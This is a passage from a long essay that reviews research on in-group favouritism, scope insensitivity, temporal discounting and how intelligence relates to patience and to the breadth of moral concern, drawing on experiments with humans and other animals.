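*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of many such experiments. It measured favouritism by the effect size d, which is the average treatment of insiders minus that of outsiders, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual decisions vary). The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen insider gets more than a randomly chosen outsider, assuming that decisions follow a bell curve. Without favouritism, this chance would be 50%.

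| Experiments | d | Chance that the insider gets more |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.32 | 59% |
| Dictator games (one player divides the money) | 0.19 | 55% |
| Social dilemmas (each gains by keeping, but all gain if all give) | 0.42 | 62% |
| Fellow nationals, 42 countries | 0.22 | 56% |

The last row comes from *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, by Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021). They gave each of 18,411 people 10 units of money, mostly hypothetical, and doubled whatever each person gave to a partner. The partner was a fellow national, a foreigner or someone of unstated nationality. People gave away 41% of their money on average and significantly favoured fellow nationals in 39 of the 42 countries. Favouritism varied about ten times as much between people in the same country as between countries.

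People may favour insiders because they expect insiders to reciprocate, which would explain why the effect is larger in social dilemmas. Romano's participants did expect more from fellow nationals. But in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) found favouritism even when nobody could reciprocate. They divided participants into two groups by their taste in paintings and offered each person a choice of 3,600 or 2,700 points. Taking the larger amount left someone in a later study 900 points worse off. When that person would come from their own group, 58% of participants took the smaller amount, compared with 49% when the group was unstated and 41% when it was the other group.

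Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found a much stronger preference. They put 1,850 people into groups based on a colour task, and the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the recipient was an insider. At that ratio, someone who is generous to 25% of outsiders would be generous to 60% of insiders. But the participants had just competed with an outsider for a bonus, which the researchers added to make the groups matter more, so the result may reflect rivalry as well as group membership.

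People don't always favour their own group. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* reports a game between people from different centres of a mentoring programme. About 68% treated both centres alike, 16% favoured their own and 16% favoured the other.

### Do people want to harm outsiders?

Balliet's and Romano's teams both concluded that people mainly give insiders extra help rather than treating outsiders worse than anyone else. In Imada's results, however, people sacrificed less for outsiders than for people whose group was not stated. These games also can't reveal much hostility, because the worst a player can do is keep the money.

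Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, point out another problem. A completely selfish person gives nothing to anyone, and so appears unbiased. This may be why the more generous people in Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's study seemed more biased. Böhm and colleagues therefore had people divide money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves. They took 2,156 measurements in five studies of participants including German football fans and American Democrats and Republicans. About half of the measurements showed no bias, and 43% showed a preference for the insider without a wish to harm the outsider. The remaining 6% or so showed other patterns, including a wish to harm outsiders.

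The results depended on who the outsiders were. One of the studies took place among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who often have deadly conflicts with their neighbours. When the outsider came from a hostile group, 100 of 111 people favoured the insider, but again they made no special effort to harm the outsider.

How strongly people favour their own group also depends on local relations between groups. Ross and Pisor, in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, put a coin on a photograph of each adult in two Colombian communities and let people take coins for themselves. In the inland community, Afrocolombians and the indigenous Emberá each took more from the other group than from their own. In the coastal community, where the two groups often share food, Afrocolombians were at least as likely to leave coins for the Emberá as for other Afrocolombians. A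 difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain why the two communities differed.

### Could war have made people generous?

Generosity to one's group and hostility to outsiders both put an individual at a disadvantage, because generous people provide benefits that selfish members enjoy without contributing, and hostile people miss out on trade. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, used a computer model to show how the two traits could still have evolved together.

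The model has 20 groups of 26 people. Each person is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant or parochial. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant people aren't hostile and selfish people won't risk their lives for the group. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B are parochial altruists, and everyone else is tolerant. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) outlines what happens when they meet:

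1. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in A times the share in B, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The chance of a hostile one is therefore 76%.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the gap between the two shares of fighters, here 20%. Evenly matched groups avoid war.
3. If there is a war, A has a 60% chance of winning. Otherwise it is a draw.
4. About 14% of the fighters on each side die. If A wins, a further share of B dies, equal to 2.5 times the gap, or half of its survivors. A loses 8% of its members and B loses 53%.
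5. Children of A's survivors take the empty places in both groups.

In the simulation, parochial altruists die more often than other members of their group. But groups with many of them win more wars and replace the losers, so parochialism and altruism can spread together. Neither can spread alone, because tolerant altruists don't start wars and selfish parochial people don't fight in them. The simulated population spends most of its time in either a peaceful state, where about 4% of people are parochial altruists, or a warlike state, where about two thirds are. The switch from peace to war can take less than 5,000 years.

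The model's warlike state requires 3.6% of the population to die in war each generation, less than a third of the rate Bowles estimated for early humans. But researchers disagree about how common war was before farming. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. Most arose from causes such as personal or family disputes, and lone attackers carried out more than half.

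The model's risks of fighting may also be unrealistically high. Raiders in small societies, like chimpanzee raiders, often prefer ambushes that put them in little danger. If they also gain status or loot, they needn't be altruists. The model's wars are also extremely destructive, since a gap of 40 percentage points is enough to wipe out the losing group. Parochial altruists became less common when Choi and Bowles reduced the losers' civilian deaths.

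According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible. A cultural version, in which people learn these attitudes from experience, remains possible, but the Nyangatom evidence only partly fits it. Nyangatom living near the border, where there was more fighting, were more generous to their own group than those further inland were (d = 0.40), but no more biased against the enemy. Choi and Bowles accept that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, and that upbringing can override hostility to outsiders.

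If some version of the model is right, it poses a problem for Doctor and colleagues' view that intelligence and compassion increase each other. Intelligence plays no part in the model, in which people become more generous to their own group only as they become more hostile to everyone else.

### Help for distant strangers

The experiments suggest that people value outsiders only a little less than insiders. *Factors impacting effective altruism* cites a study in which people were willing to donate about 30% more to flood victims from their own country than to foreign victims.

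Actual spending is much more lopsided than the choices people make in experiments. Rich countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, or 0.33% of their national income. They spend roughly a fifth of their income, about 60 times as much, on pensions, health care and other support for their own residents. This comparison exaggerates the bias because much of the domestic spending is closer to insurance than to generosity, although governments also give aid for strategic reasons. The difference from the experiments may arise partly because experimenters present the foreigner and the fellow national side by side, whereas distant strangers are easy to ignore in daily life.

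Some people's concern extends much further. A few hundred Americans a year donate a kidney to a stranger. In 2017 Kruti Vekaria and colleagues asked such donors to choose between keeping money and sharing it with others, from the people closest to them to near-strangers. Most people become much less generous as the other person becomes more distant, but the donors' generosity declined far less.

Human concern also extends to other species. Britain outlawed cruelty to farm animals in 1822, and many countries now have similar laws. Yet people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. In 2021 Matti Wilks and colleagues asked children and adults whom they would save from a sinking boat. Most of the children would save several dogs rather than one person, while almost all the adults would save one person rather than 100 dogs. Adults reason better than children, so better reasoning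 doesn't automatically lead people to give animals more weight, though adults may have good reasons for putting people first.

### Why did moral concern widen?

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral concern has spread over history from the family and tribe to the nation, then to all humanity, and is beginning to include animals. He attributed much of this spread to reasoning. People who have to defend their conduct to others can't just say that it benefits them; they need a reason that others could accept, and such a reason often applies to outsiders too. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it may carry people to conclusions they didn't intend to reach.

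If Singer is right, this is some of the best support for a link between intelligence and wider concern. Steven Pinker made the link more explicit in 2011, suggesting that the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores, about three points a decade, had helped make people more humane. The timing is a problem, however, because Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, long before anyone measured IQ. The period of rising scores also includes the Holocaust, which a highly educated country carried out.

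Trade is another possible cause. The historian Thomas Haskell argued in 1985 that commerce taught people to keep promises to strangers and to think about the distant effects of their actions. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) provides some support. In experiments in 15 societies, people made fairer offers to an anonymous partner where households bought a larger share of their food. But the partners came from the same community, so the results don't show that markets widen concern to outsiders, and merchants traded in slaves for centuries before abolition.

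The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell emphasised security and institutions in 2018. They think people can extend concern to outsiders when they are reasonably safe from disease, hunger and attack, and that concern may narrow again when those threats return. In experiments, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found less favouritism in countries with more effective governments, but Romano and colleagues found no such link in a larger set of countries.

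These explanations are compatible, since argument might persuade people that excluding someone is arbitrary, while security makes it easier to act on that belief. Historians also point to resistance by enslaved people, including the Haitian Revolution. Inherited intelligence can't have changed much in two or three centuries, so it doesn't explain why concern widened so quickly, though learned ways of reasoning might.

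### What people can care about

Levin could fairly reply that the cone marks what humans *can* care about, so most people's failure to donate a kidney doesn't make it smaller. A few donors and abolitionists are enough to show that human concern can extend to strangers, but nobody has shown that a chimpanzee can care about a stranger it will never meet.

A critic could reply that this capacity is a poor guide to whom people will actually help. The Afrocolombians on the coast and those inland presumably have much the same capacity for concern, yet they treat the Emberá differently. Chimpanzees and bonobos show a similar contrast. Intelligence may limit how far concern can extend, but people usually stay well within that limit. How far their concern does extend seems to depend more on who the outsiders are and how the groups get along.

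## Does human concern keep pace with numbers and with distance in time?

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska, and the oil killed as many as 250,000 birds. Economists put a price on such losses with *contingent valuation*, a survey that asks people how much they would pay for something nobody sells. Exxon, which faced a large bill, hired a team to test whether the answers could be trusted.

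*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They read that migrating waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, depending on the version of the questionnaire. Each person wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets each year, through higher prices.

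| Birds saved per year | Average payment | Payment per bird | Payment if each bird counted as much as in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents | $800 |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents | $8,000 |

Dividing the payment by the number of birds gives the value of one bird's life, which falls by about 99% from the first row to the last. The extra 198,000 birds added $8 to the average payment, so each was worth about a thousandth as much as one of the first 2,000. The $8 may be due to chance, since the differences between the groups were not statistically significant and the median payment was $25 in all three. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity*: concern or willingness to pay hardly rises with the number affected.

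### Why the number made so little difference

Few households could pay $8,000 a year for birds, so we shouldn't expect people's answers to match the last column of the table. But a limited budget doesn't explain why people stopped at $88. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues*, reject the budget explanation because the sums are so small.

Some researchers think that people asked how much they would pay to save birds from oil picture one typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. On this account, they offer to pay according to how bad the image feels, and the image is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. The same habit affects judgements unrelated to compassion. For example, people tend to judge a painful medical procedure they have been through by its typical moments and give little weight to how long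 it lasted. Scope insensitivity may therefore be a general weakness in how people judge quantities rather than a special limit on how much they care.

Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested in 1992 that people in these surveys are buying moral satisfaction. If so, saving 2,000 birds may provide as much of it as saving 200,000. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replies that motives hardly matter to an economist, provided that people would really pay. That's reasonable for setting damages, but motives matter if we want to know how far concern extends, because someone who pays for moral satisfaction may not care whether more birds are saved.

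### The economists' reply

Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups were offered different amounts of something and the group offered more was willing to pay significantly more. He blames the exceptions mainly on small samples and poor surveys. The bird survey was a quick questionnaire in a mall, and a few very large answers distorted its averages. When he trimmed the extreme answers, the amount people said they would pay rose with the percentage of birds saved, although he accepts that the study is probably still a case of scope insensitivity.

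Respondents can also pay close attention to what they would be paying for. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, people valued two successive rises in the water level but cared little for a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. They evidently weren't just assuming that more water was better.

A statistically significant increase can still be small. The table puts four results on a common scale by assuming that each doubling of the amount raises payment by the same percentage. If people valued every unit equally, the last column would show 10 in every row.

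| What people were paying for | Increase in amount | Increase in payment | Equivalent for a tenfold increase in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Safer drinking water | 600 times | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Preventing road injuries in Britain | 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Protecting wilderness in the western US | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |

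The bird study is an extreme case, but payments in all four studies fell far short of keeping pace with the numbers. More recent surveys give similar results. In *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) asked Norwegians about expanding renewable energy. A 10% increase in the amount on offer raised what they were willing to pay by 1.3% to 5.8%.

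Economists disagree about how large the response should be. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) argue in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* that most studies can't show whether it is large enough, and that one that could showed too small an effect. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who carried out that study, reply in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the criticism is based on a misreading. Dugstad and colleagues point out that standard economic theory is compatible with almost any response between none and a proportional one.

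This defence works better for wilderness than for lives. Someone who already has 50 protected areas to enjoy may sensibly pay less for another. But if we care about victims for their own sake, the last victim matters as much as the first. Birds fall in between, because a person who cares only about the survival of the species needn't worry much about 200,000 deaths in a population of 8.5 million.

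### One child or several

If people respond to an image, a single victim might even get more help than a group, because one child is easier to picture than eight. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports several tests of this idea. Swedish students read about a hungry girl called Rokia, a hungry boy called Moussa, or both, with photographs. When the donations were hypothetical, students offered an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the pair. Another group, who could donate money they had just earned, gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to the pair, or about 11 kronor per child for the pair.

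Västfjäll and colleagues call this decline *compassion fade*, and suggest that it can begin with the second victim. The evidence is weaker for real donations than for hypothetical ones. The difference of 3 kronor is statistically significant only if we assume beforehand that donations could change in just one direction. In a further experiment, each student saw appeals for one, two and eight children. Donations again fell as the number of children rose, but only from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two. It is safer to conclude that adding a second child did not increase donations than that it reduced compassion.

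A related finding, the *identifiable victim effect*, is that people give more to a particular person with a name and a face than to victims described by statistics. In experiments reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people gave more than twice as much to a girl named Rokia as to the millions of Africans short of food. Teaching people about this inconsistency made them give less to Rokia and no more to the millions.

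The effect has not held up well. In 2024 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with about 1,000 people and found no sign of it, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Their margin of error implies that identifying the victim explained at most 0.3% of the variation in donations. The donations were hypothetical, which could have weakened the effect, although compassion fade was strongest with hypothetical donations. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated another classic experiment with 2,003 people. Identifying a single victim again made no difference, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*.

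These failures suggest that a name and a photograph add little to what people offer, but they don't show that concern keeps pace with numbers. Maier and colleagues found that people offered about as much to one child as to millions, which they interpret as scope insensitivity.

### A year's wait and a minute's wait

In 2022 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues published a study of temporal discounting among 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere chose between sums scaled to local incomes. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still refused, $750.

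We can compare these choices with a marmoset's using the formula for animals' wait times. Someone who finds $500 now and $550 in a year equally attractive has a discount rate (k) of 0.1 per year. At that rate, they would wait 20 years for three times as much money. Someone who would need $750 in a year to give up $500 now has a k of 0.5 and would wait four years. Marmosets waited 14 seconds for three times as much food, and chimpanzees waited about two minutes. Taken at face value, the more patient person's discount rate is about 44 million times lower than the marmoset's.

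This comparison is unfair for several reasons. Money doesn't spoil, and people can spend it on whatever they need next year, whereas food is most useful to a hungry animal now. People can also get on with their lives while they wait a year for $550, but a monkey in a waiting test has nothing else to do. An experimenter can explain a one-year delay to a person in a sentence, but an animal has to learn each delay by experience and may misunderstand the task. The money in most large surveys is also hypothetical, though this probably matters least, since studies that compare real and hypothetical money have usually found similar discounting.

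When people and apes do the same task, the apes can be more willing to wait. Rosati, Stevens and colleagues let chimpanzees and people choose between two pieces of food now and six after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited in about 70% of trials and the people in about 20%. In 2009 Koji Jimura and colleagues offered thirsty students a small amount of a drink now or a larger amount later, and the students valued the drink less even when the delay was under a minute.

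People aren't necessarily less patient than chimpanzees, since a student who won't wait for a snack in a test can buy one on the way home. Animal tests with delays of seconds clearly measure something different from human surveys with delays of years. Humans have no obvious advantage in a fair test of patience, but they can understand a choice about next year, and nobody has found a way to offer a chimpanzee such a choice.

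How patient people are also depends on where they live. Ruggeri and colleagues found discounting everywhere, but it was stronger in countries with more inequality and higher inflation. Strong discounting can be rational, because if prices rise by 50% in a year, $750 next year buys only what $500 buys today.

Gul Deniz Salali and Andrea Migliano found something similar in 2015 among the Mbendjele of the Congo Basin, who traditionally live by hunting and gathering. They offered people one stock cube straight away or five the next day. Most people in forest camps took the one cube, while those living in a town were more willing to wait. Camp members are expected to share what they have, so a person who waits may not get to keep the extra four, and choosing one cube now doesn't show that forest-dwellers can't think about tomorrow.

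### People not yet born

People who wait for money benefit their own future selves. To measure concern for later generations, Maureen Cropper and colleagues asked Americans in the early 1990s to choose between programmes that would save different numbers of lives at different times. The typical respondent valued saving one life now as much as saving about six in 25 years or 44 in 100 years.

By this measure, a person alive a century from now counts for about 2% of a person alive today. But many respondents thought future technology would save those people anyway, so their answers partly reflect optimism. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2003 Shane Frederick asked people directly to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, and most judged them equally bad. Other ways of asking produced anything from strong discounting to none.

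The same pattern holds for numbers of victims. Each person in the bird survey saw only one of the three figures, and Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade note that numbers have more influence when people can compare several. Anyone in the first group understood the quantity and could have said that 200,000 dead birds are worse than 2,000, but nothing in the question led them to adjust their payment for it.

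A person can therefore know what a million deaths means, or work out how old a child born today will be in 2100, and still give either fact almost no weight. In Levin's diagram, the year 2200 and a million strangers both lie inside the human cone, but the outline doesn't show how strongly the agent cares about them, so two people with identical cones could spend their lives very differently.

People make some sacrifices for those who come later. In Imada's 2025 experiment, about half the participants gave up points to spare someone in a later study a loss. But that person would arrive soon, so the result shows willingness to help a successor more than concern for the distant future.

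### Writing, calendars and institutions

Much of the human advantage in reasoning about distant times comes from tools that no individual invents alone. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758, when he would have been 102. He relied on records of where comets had appeared in 1531 and 1607, long before he was born. The comet returned on schedule, 16 years after his death. Halley was exceptionally clever, but he could not have predicted the return from the one appearance he saw himself, without those records and a calendar to date them.

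Words for numbers also seem to matter. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember the number. Someone who can't keep track of exactly eight objects will struggle to compare 20,000 deaths with 200,000, however intelligent they are.

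Claims that grammar affects patience have weaker support. In 2013 the economist Keith Chen reported that people save more if their language lets them talk about the future in the present tense, as German does with "tomorrow it rains". But related languages share both grammar and culture, so culture could explain the link. Phylogenetic regression addresses the same kind of problem in animals. In 2015, when Chen and two linguists controlled for how languages are related, the link shrank, and it disappeared in their strictest test.

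Institutions can get people to prepare for the distant future without getting them to think about it. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose from 49% to 86%. Many of the extra savers were preparing for a retirement decades away just by not opting out, much as a ground squirrel fattens without any notion of winter, although whoever designed the pension plan did have retirement in mind.

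Institutions can also make existing concern more effective. In a 2014 experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, groups of five took units from a shared pool, which refilled for the next group only if they left at least half. Most people took a sustainable amount, but a greedy minority was enough to exhaust nearly every pool. When the players voted on how much to take and everyone had to take the median amount, the pools survived. The vote stopped the minority from taking more than the rest, without requiring anyone to care more.

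Giving future people a representative may help too. In 2017 Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had groups of three choose between a larger payment and one that left more for the next group. Only 28% of groups chose to leave more, compared with 60% when one member was assigned to speak for later groups.

Other institutions, such as elections, can shorten planning horizons. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward governments for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although they estimated that each dollar of preparation saves about $15 in later damage. Even politicians who know this have an electoral reason to spend on relief after a disaster rather than on preparation before it.

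Whether any of this counts as individual intelligence depends on what we count as the agent. Levin could treat a pension fund or a state as an agent with a longer reach than its members, as he does with insect colonies. Much of the reach that makes humans look exceptional would then belong to the collective, and we would need to compare it with a measure of the collective's intelligence. If the person is the agent, the records and calendars are aids, and a fair comparison with apes would use people who have neither.

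Intelligence made the longest human planning horizons possible, in the sense that it took intelligence to invent writing and pensions, which no other species has done. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, and people were probably roughly as intelligent before it, so a change in inherited ability can't explain how much further ahead they have since learned to plan.

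## Within a species, do more intelligent individuals care further ahead and more widely?

Comparing members of one species removes most of the differences in size, diet and ancestry that complicate comparisons between species. If intelligence extends an individual's goals, the better problem-solvers within a species should be more patient and care about a wider range of others.

### Patience and intelligence in people

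Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies of temporal discounting. People with higher intelligence scores discounted delayed rewards less, with a correlation of 0.23. The square of that correlation is about 0.05, so intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in discounting. Shamosh and Gray found no sign of publication bias, which can inflate an average like this because positive results are easier to publish.

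The table adds three studies cited in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*. The last column gives the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the more patient, assuming that both traits follow a bell curve. If the traits were unrelated, this chance would be 50%.

| Study | Correlation | Variation explained | Chance that the more intelligent person is more patient |
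|---|---|---|---|
| Shamosh and Gray (24 studies) | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |
| Mischel and Metzner (children choosing sweets) | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Isen and colleagues | 0.17–0.28 | 3–8% | 55–59% |
| Steinberg and colleagues (935 people) | 0.27–0.31 | 7–10% | 59–60% |

The link with intelligence is consistent but weak, and discounting is a poor measure of how far ahead people think. In Steinberg's study, people who said they thought more about the future discounted only slightly less; the correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. In a study of 154 people, those with more vivid mental imagery discounted more, and four weeks of visualisation practice made a smaller group slightly less patient. But prompting people to imagine particular future events tends to make them more patient, so what people imagine may matter more than how vividly they can imagine it.

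### Chimpanzees, cuttlefish and jays

Beran and Hopkins (2018), in *Self-Control in Chimpanzees Relates to General Intelligence*, gave 40 chimpanzees a set of problems such as judging quantities and following someone's gaze. None of these tested self-control, so the study avoids the overlap in Deaner's comparison of primates. In a separate self-control task, a chimpanzee that chose the larger, later reward then had to keep waiting while the food built up.

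Chimpanzees with higher g scores were better at continuing to wait once they had chosen to. Their scores were less closely related to how often they chose to wait, which is a better measure of how much they valued the later reward. The result therefore supports a link between intelligence and inhibitory control more than one between intelligence and caring further ahead. Beran and Hopkins call the relation strong. In a sample of 40, a correlation must exceed about 0.31, which corresponds to 10% of the variation, to be statistically significant.

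Hopkins, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) with better task-based delay of gratification skills*, found that among 88 chimpanzees, people rated those better at delaying gratification as more intelligent and less impulsive. Ratings are weaker evidence than test scores, because raters may mistake patience for intelligence.

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, the cuttlefish that waited longer were also better at reversal learning. But the study tested only six animals, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Cuttlefish Show Impressive Ability to Exert Self-Control*. With so few, a correlation is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.81, which accounts for 66% of the variation, so the study could detect only a very strong relation and would probably exaggerate a weaker one. Reversal learning also depends partly on self-control,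 so the two tests may partly measure the same ability.

The strongest result comes from *Waiting for a better possibility* (Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton, 2022). The researchers ranked ten Eurasian jays on five tests of memory and learning, then measured how long each bird would wait for a mealworm while its second-favourite food was within reach. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.956, which implies that the better performer was also the more patient in 44 of the 45 possible pairs of birds.

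This result looks implausibly strong. The tests would have to be almost free of error to produce it, but Loyant and colleagues report that tests of inhibition in animals are often unreliable. A single factor also accounted for 93% of the variation in the jays' five test scores, about twice as much as g usually explains in people. Perhaps some birds were calmer around the experimenters or keener to take part, which could have improved their results on every test, including the waiting test.

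### How widely do intelligent people care?

*Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues) introduced a measure of how widely people's concern extends. Participants place each of 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants, in one of four zones. An entity they feel personally responsible for scores 3, and one they think deserves no moral concern scores 0, so totals run from 0 to 90. People with higher totals volunteered more and were more likely to say they would die to save others.

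Researchers have mostly compared this score with politics, personality and other moral attitudes. The evidence on intelligence comes largely from related measures, such as generosity and trust. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) has the largest data set, covering about 78,000 people in 76 countries. Participants took no intelligence test, but they rated their own maths ability from 0 to 10. Each extra point went with 0.028 standard deviations more patience and 0.044 more altruism. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 3 points, they would account for roughly 0.7% of the variation in patience and 1.7% in altruism.

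Even these small figures are open to doubt, because some people may just give stronger answers to every question. Each extra point in people's rating of their own maths ability went with a 0.040 standard deviation increase in willingness to take revenge, almost the same as for altruism. Across countries, average patience and average altruism were uncorrelated (−0.01), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern for the future and concern for others grow together.

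Studies that ask people about their behavior and values disagree. *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (Tyshko, 2020) describes a study in which more intelligent people helped others more, apparently because they had more empathy and cared more about being moral. But *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports two studies with 1,320 people in which those with higher cognitive ability endorsed moral values less strongly. Other studies have found no link between intelligence and either children's moral development or adults' willingness to sacrifice one person to save several.

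Stated values may be a poor guide to whom people help. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists (people committed to doing the most good they can with their resources) and 176 other adults. The donors and effective altruists both had wider moral circles than the other adults, but neither group endorsed care as a value more strongly. Earlier research it cites found that donors stand out for empathy and effective altruists for deliberate reasoning, so a wide moral circle doesn't seem to require an unusual reliance on reasoning.

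### Education, politics and trust

Intelligence may widen people's concern indirectly, by helping them get into universities where they adopt more inclusive views. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports that the link between childhood intelligence and progressive attitudes in adulthood depends heavily on going to college. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* found that liberals were more likely than conservatives to include animals and other non-humans in their moral circle, even after controlling for age, gender and education. If education has this role, intelligence might have a different effect in a country whose universities taught different views.

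PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self directedness and benevolence study finds* describes a study that also fits this explanation. More intelligent people in the study put more weight on benevolence and on the welfare of all people. This was entirely due to *crystallised intelligence*, which draws on accumulated knowledge. *Fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is closer to what Levin means by intelligence, but it made no difference to either value.

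Trust may also connect intelligence with concern. Neuroscience News' *Childhood Adversity Blunts the Social Benefits of Intelligence* describes an analysis of more than 24,000 people in Britain, in which those with higher cognitive ability trusted others more. Kirkland et al. (2022) found that people who saw their society as more unequal had narrower moral circles, partly because they trusted others less, but that actual income inequality made no difference.

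However, if trust had a correlation of 0.2 with both intelligence and breadth of concern, this route would produce a correlation of only 0.04 between intelligence and concern, which would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in concern. Trust is also a belief about how others will behave, and a person can trust strangers without wanting to help them.

### Intelligence without concern, and concern without intelligence

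People with psychopathy are callous and manipulative and feel little remorse. Some are highly intelligent, but on average they aren't unusually so. In 2019 Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues pooled studies of psychopathy and intelligence and found a correlation of −0.07. Intelligence accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in psychopathy, so a high IQ gives almost no protection against indifference to others.

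Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, shows the opposite combination. People with the syndrome typically have an IQ of about 55 to 60, yet many are unusually warm and quick to respond to distress. When Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan had an experimenter pretend to hurt her knee in front of children, those with Williams syndrome showed more empathy than children of similar IQ with a different genetic condition. Many people with the syndrome also approach strangers indiscriminately, so some of their warmth may be a liking for company. Even so, both conditions are evidence against a tight link between intelligence and compassion, though a weak average tendency could still exist.

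### What causes the link with patience?

Intelligence might make people more patient by helping them keep a distant goal in mind. In *Individual differences in delay discounting*, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues scanned people's brains during a working-memory task and found that activity in a region at the front of the brain partly accounted for the link between intelligence and discounting. In a study of 99 students, intelligence no longer predicted discounting once the researchers controlled for executive function (skills such as working memory and inhibition) and a tendency to think about the future.

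Patience could also improve test scores, because a person who gives up on hard questions will score below their ability. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011) pooled experiments with 2,008 people and found that rewards raised IQ scores by nearly 10 points on average. In 2022 Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac ran three experiments and estimated the effect at only two or three points. An effect of that size could still explain part of a correlation as small as 0.23.

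Both traits may also depend on upbringing. In a well-known series of studies, preschool children who waited for a second marshmallow later did better at school. In 2018 Tyler Watts and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 900 children, and the link shrank by about two thirds after they controlled for family background and early ability. Waiting makes sense only if the reward is likely to arrive. In 2013 Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that children waited 12 minutes on average for a second marshmallow if the experimenter had just kept a promise, but only three minutes if she had broken one.

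Security seems to affect the link between intelligence and trust too. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* reports that in the British data, intelligence had only about half as much effect on trust among people who had disadvantaged childhoods. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* reports that the link was also much weaker in poorer countries. Intelligent people may be quicker to learn whether trusting others benefits them, which it often doesn't in a harsh environment.

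Genetic studies haven't settled the question. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025) analysed DNA from 134,935 people. Many of the genetic variants associated with steeper discounting are also associated with lower intelligence (genetic correlation −0.39). The correlation was stronger for household income (−0.43) and education (−0.57). Variants that help a child at school may lead to a well-paid job, and a person with savings can afford to wait for a larger sum, so some of the genetic overlap with intelligence may come from income.

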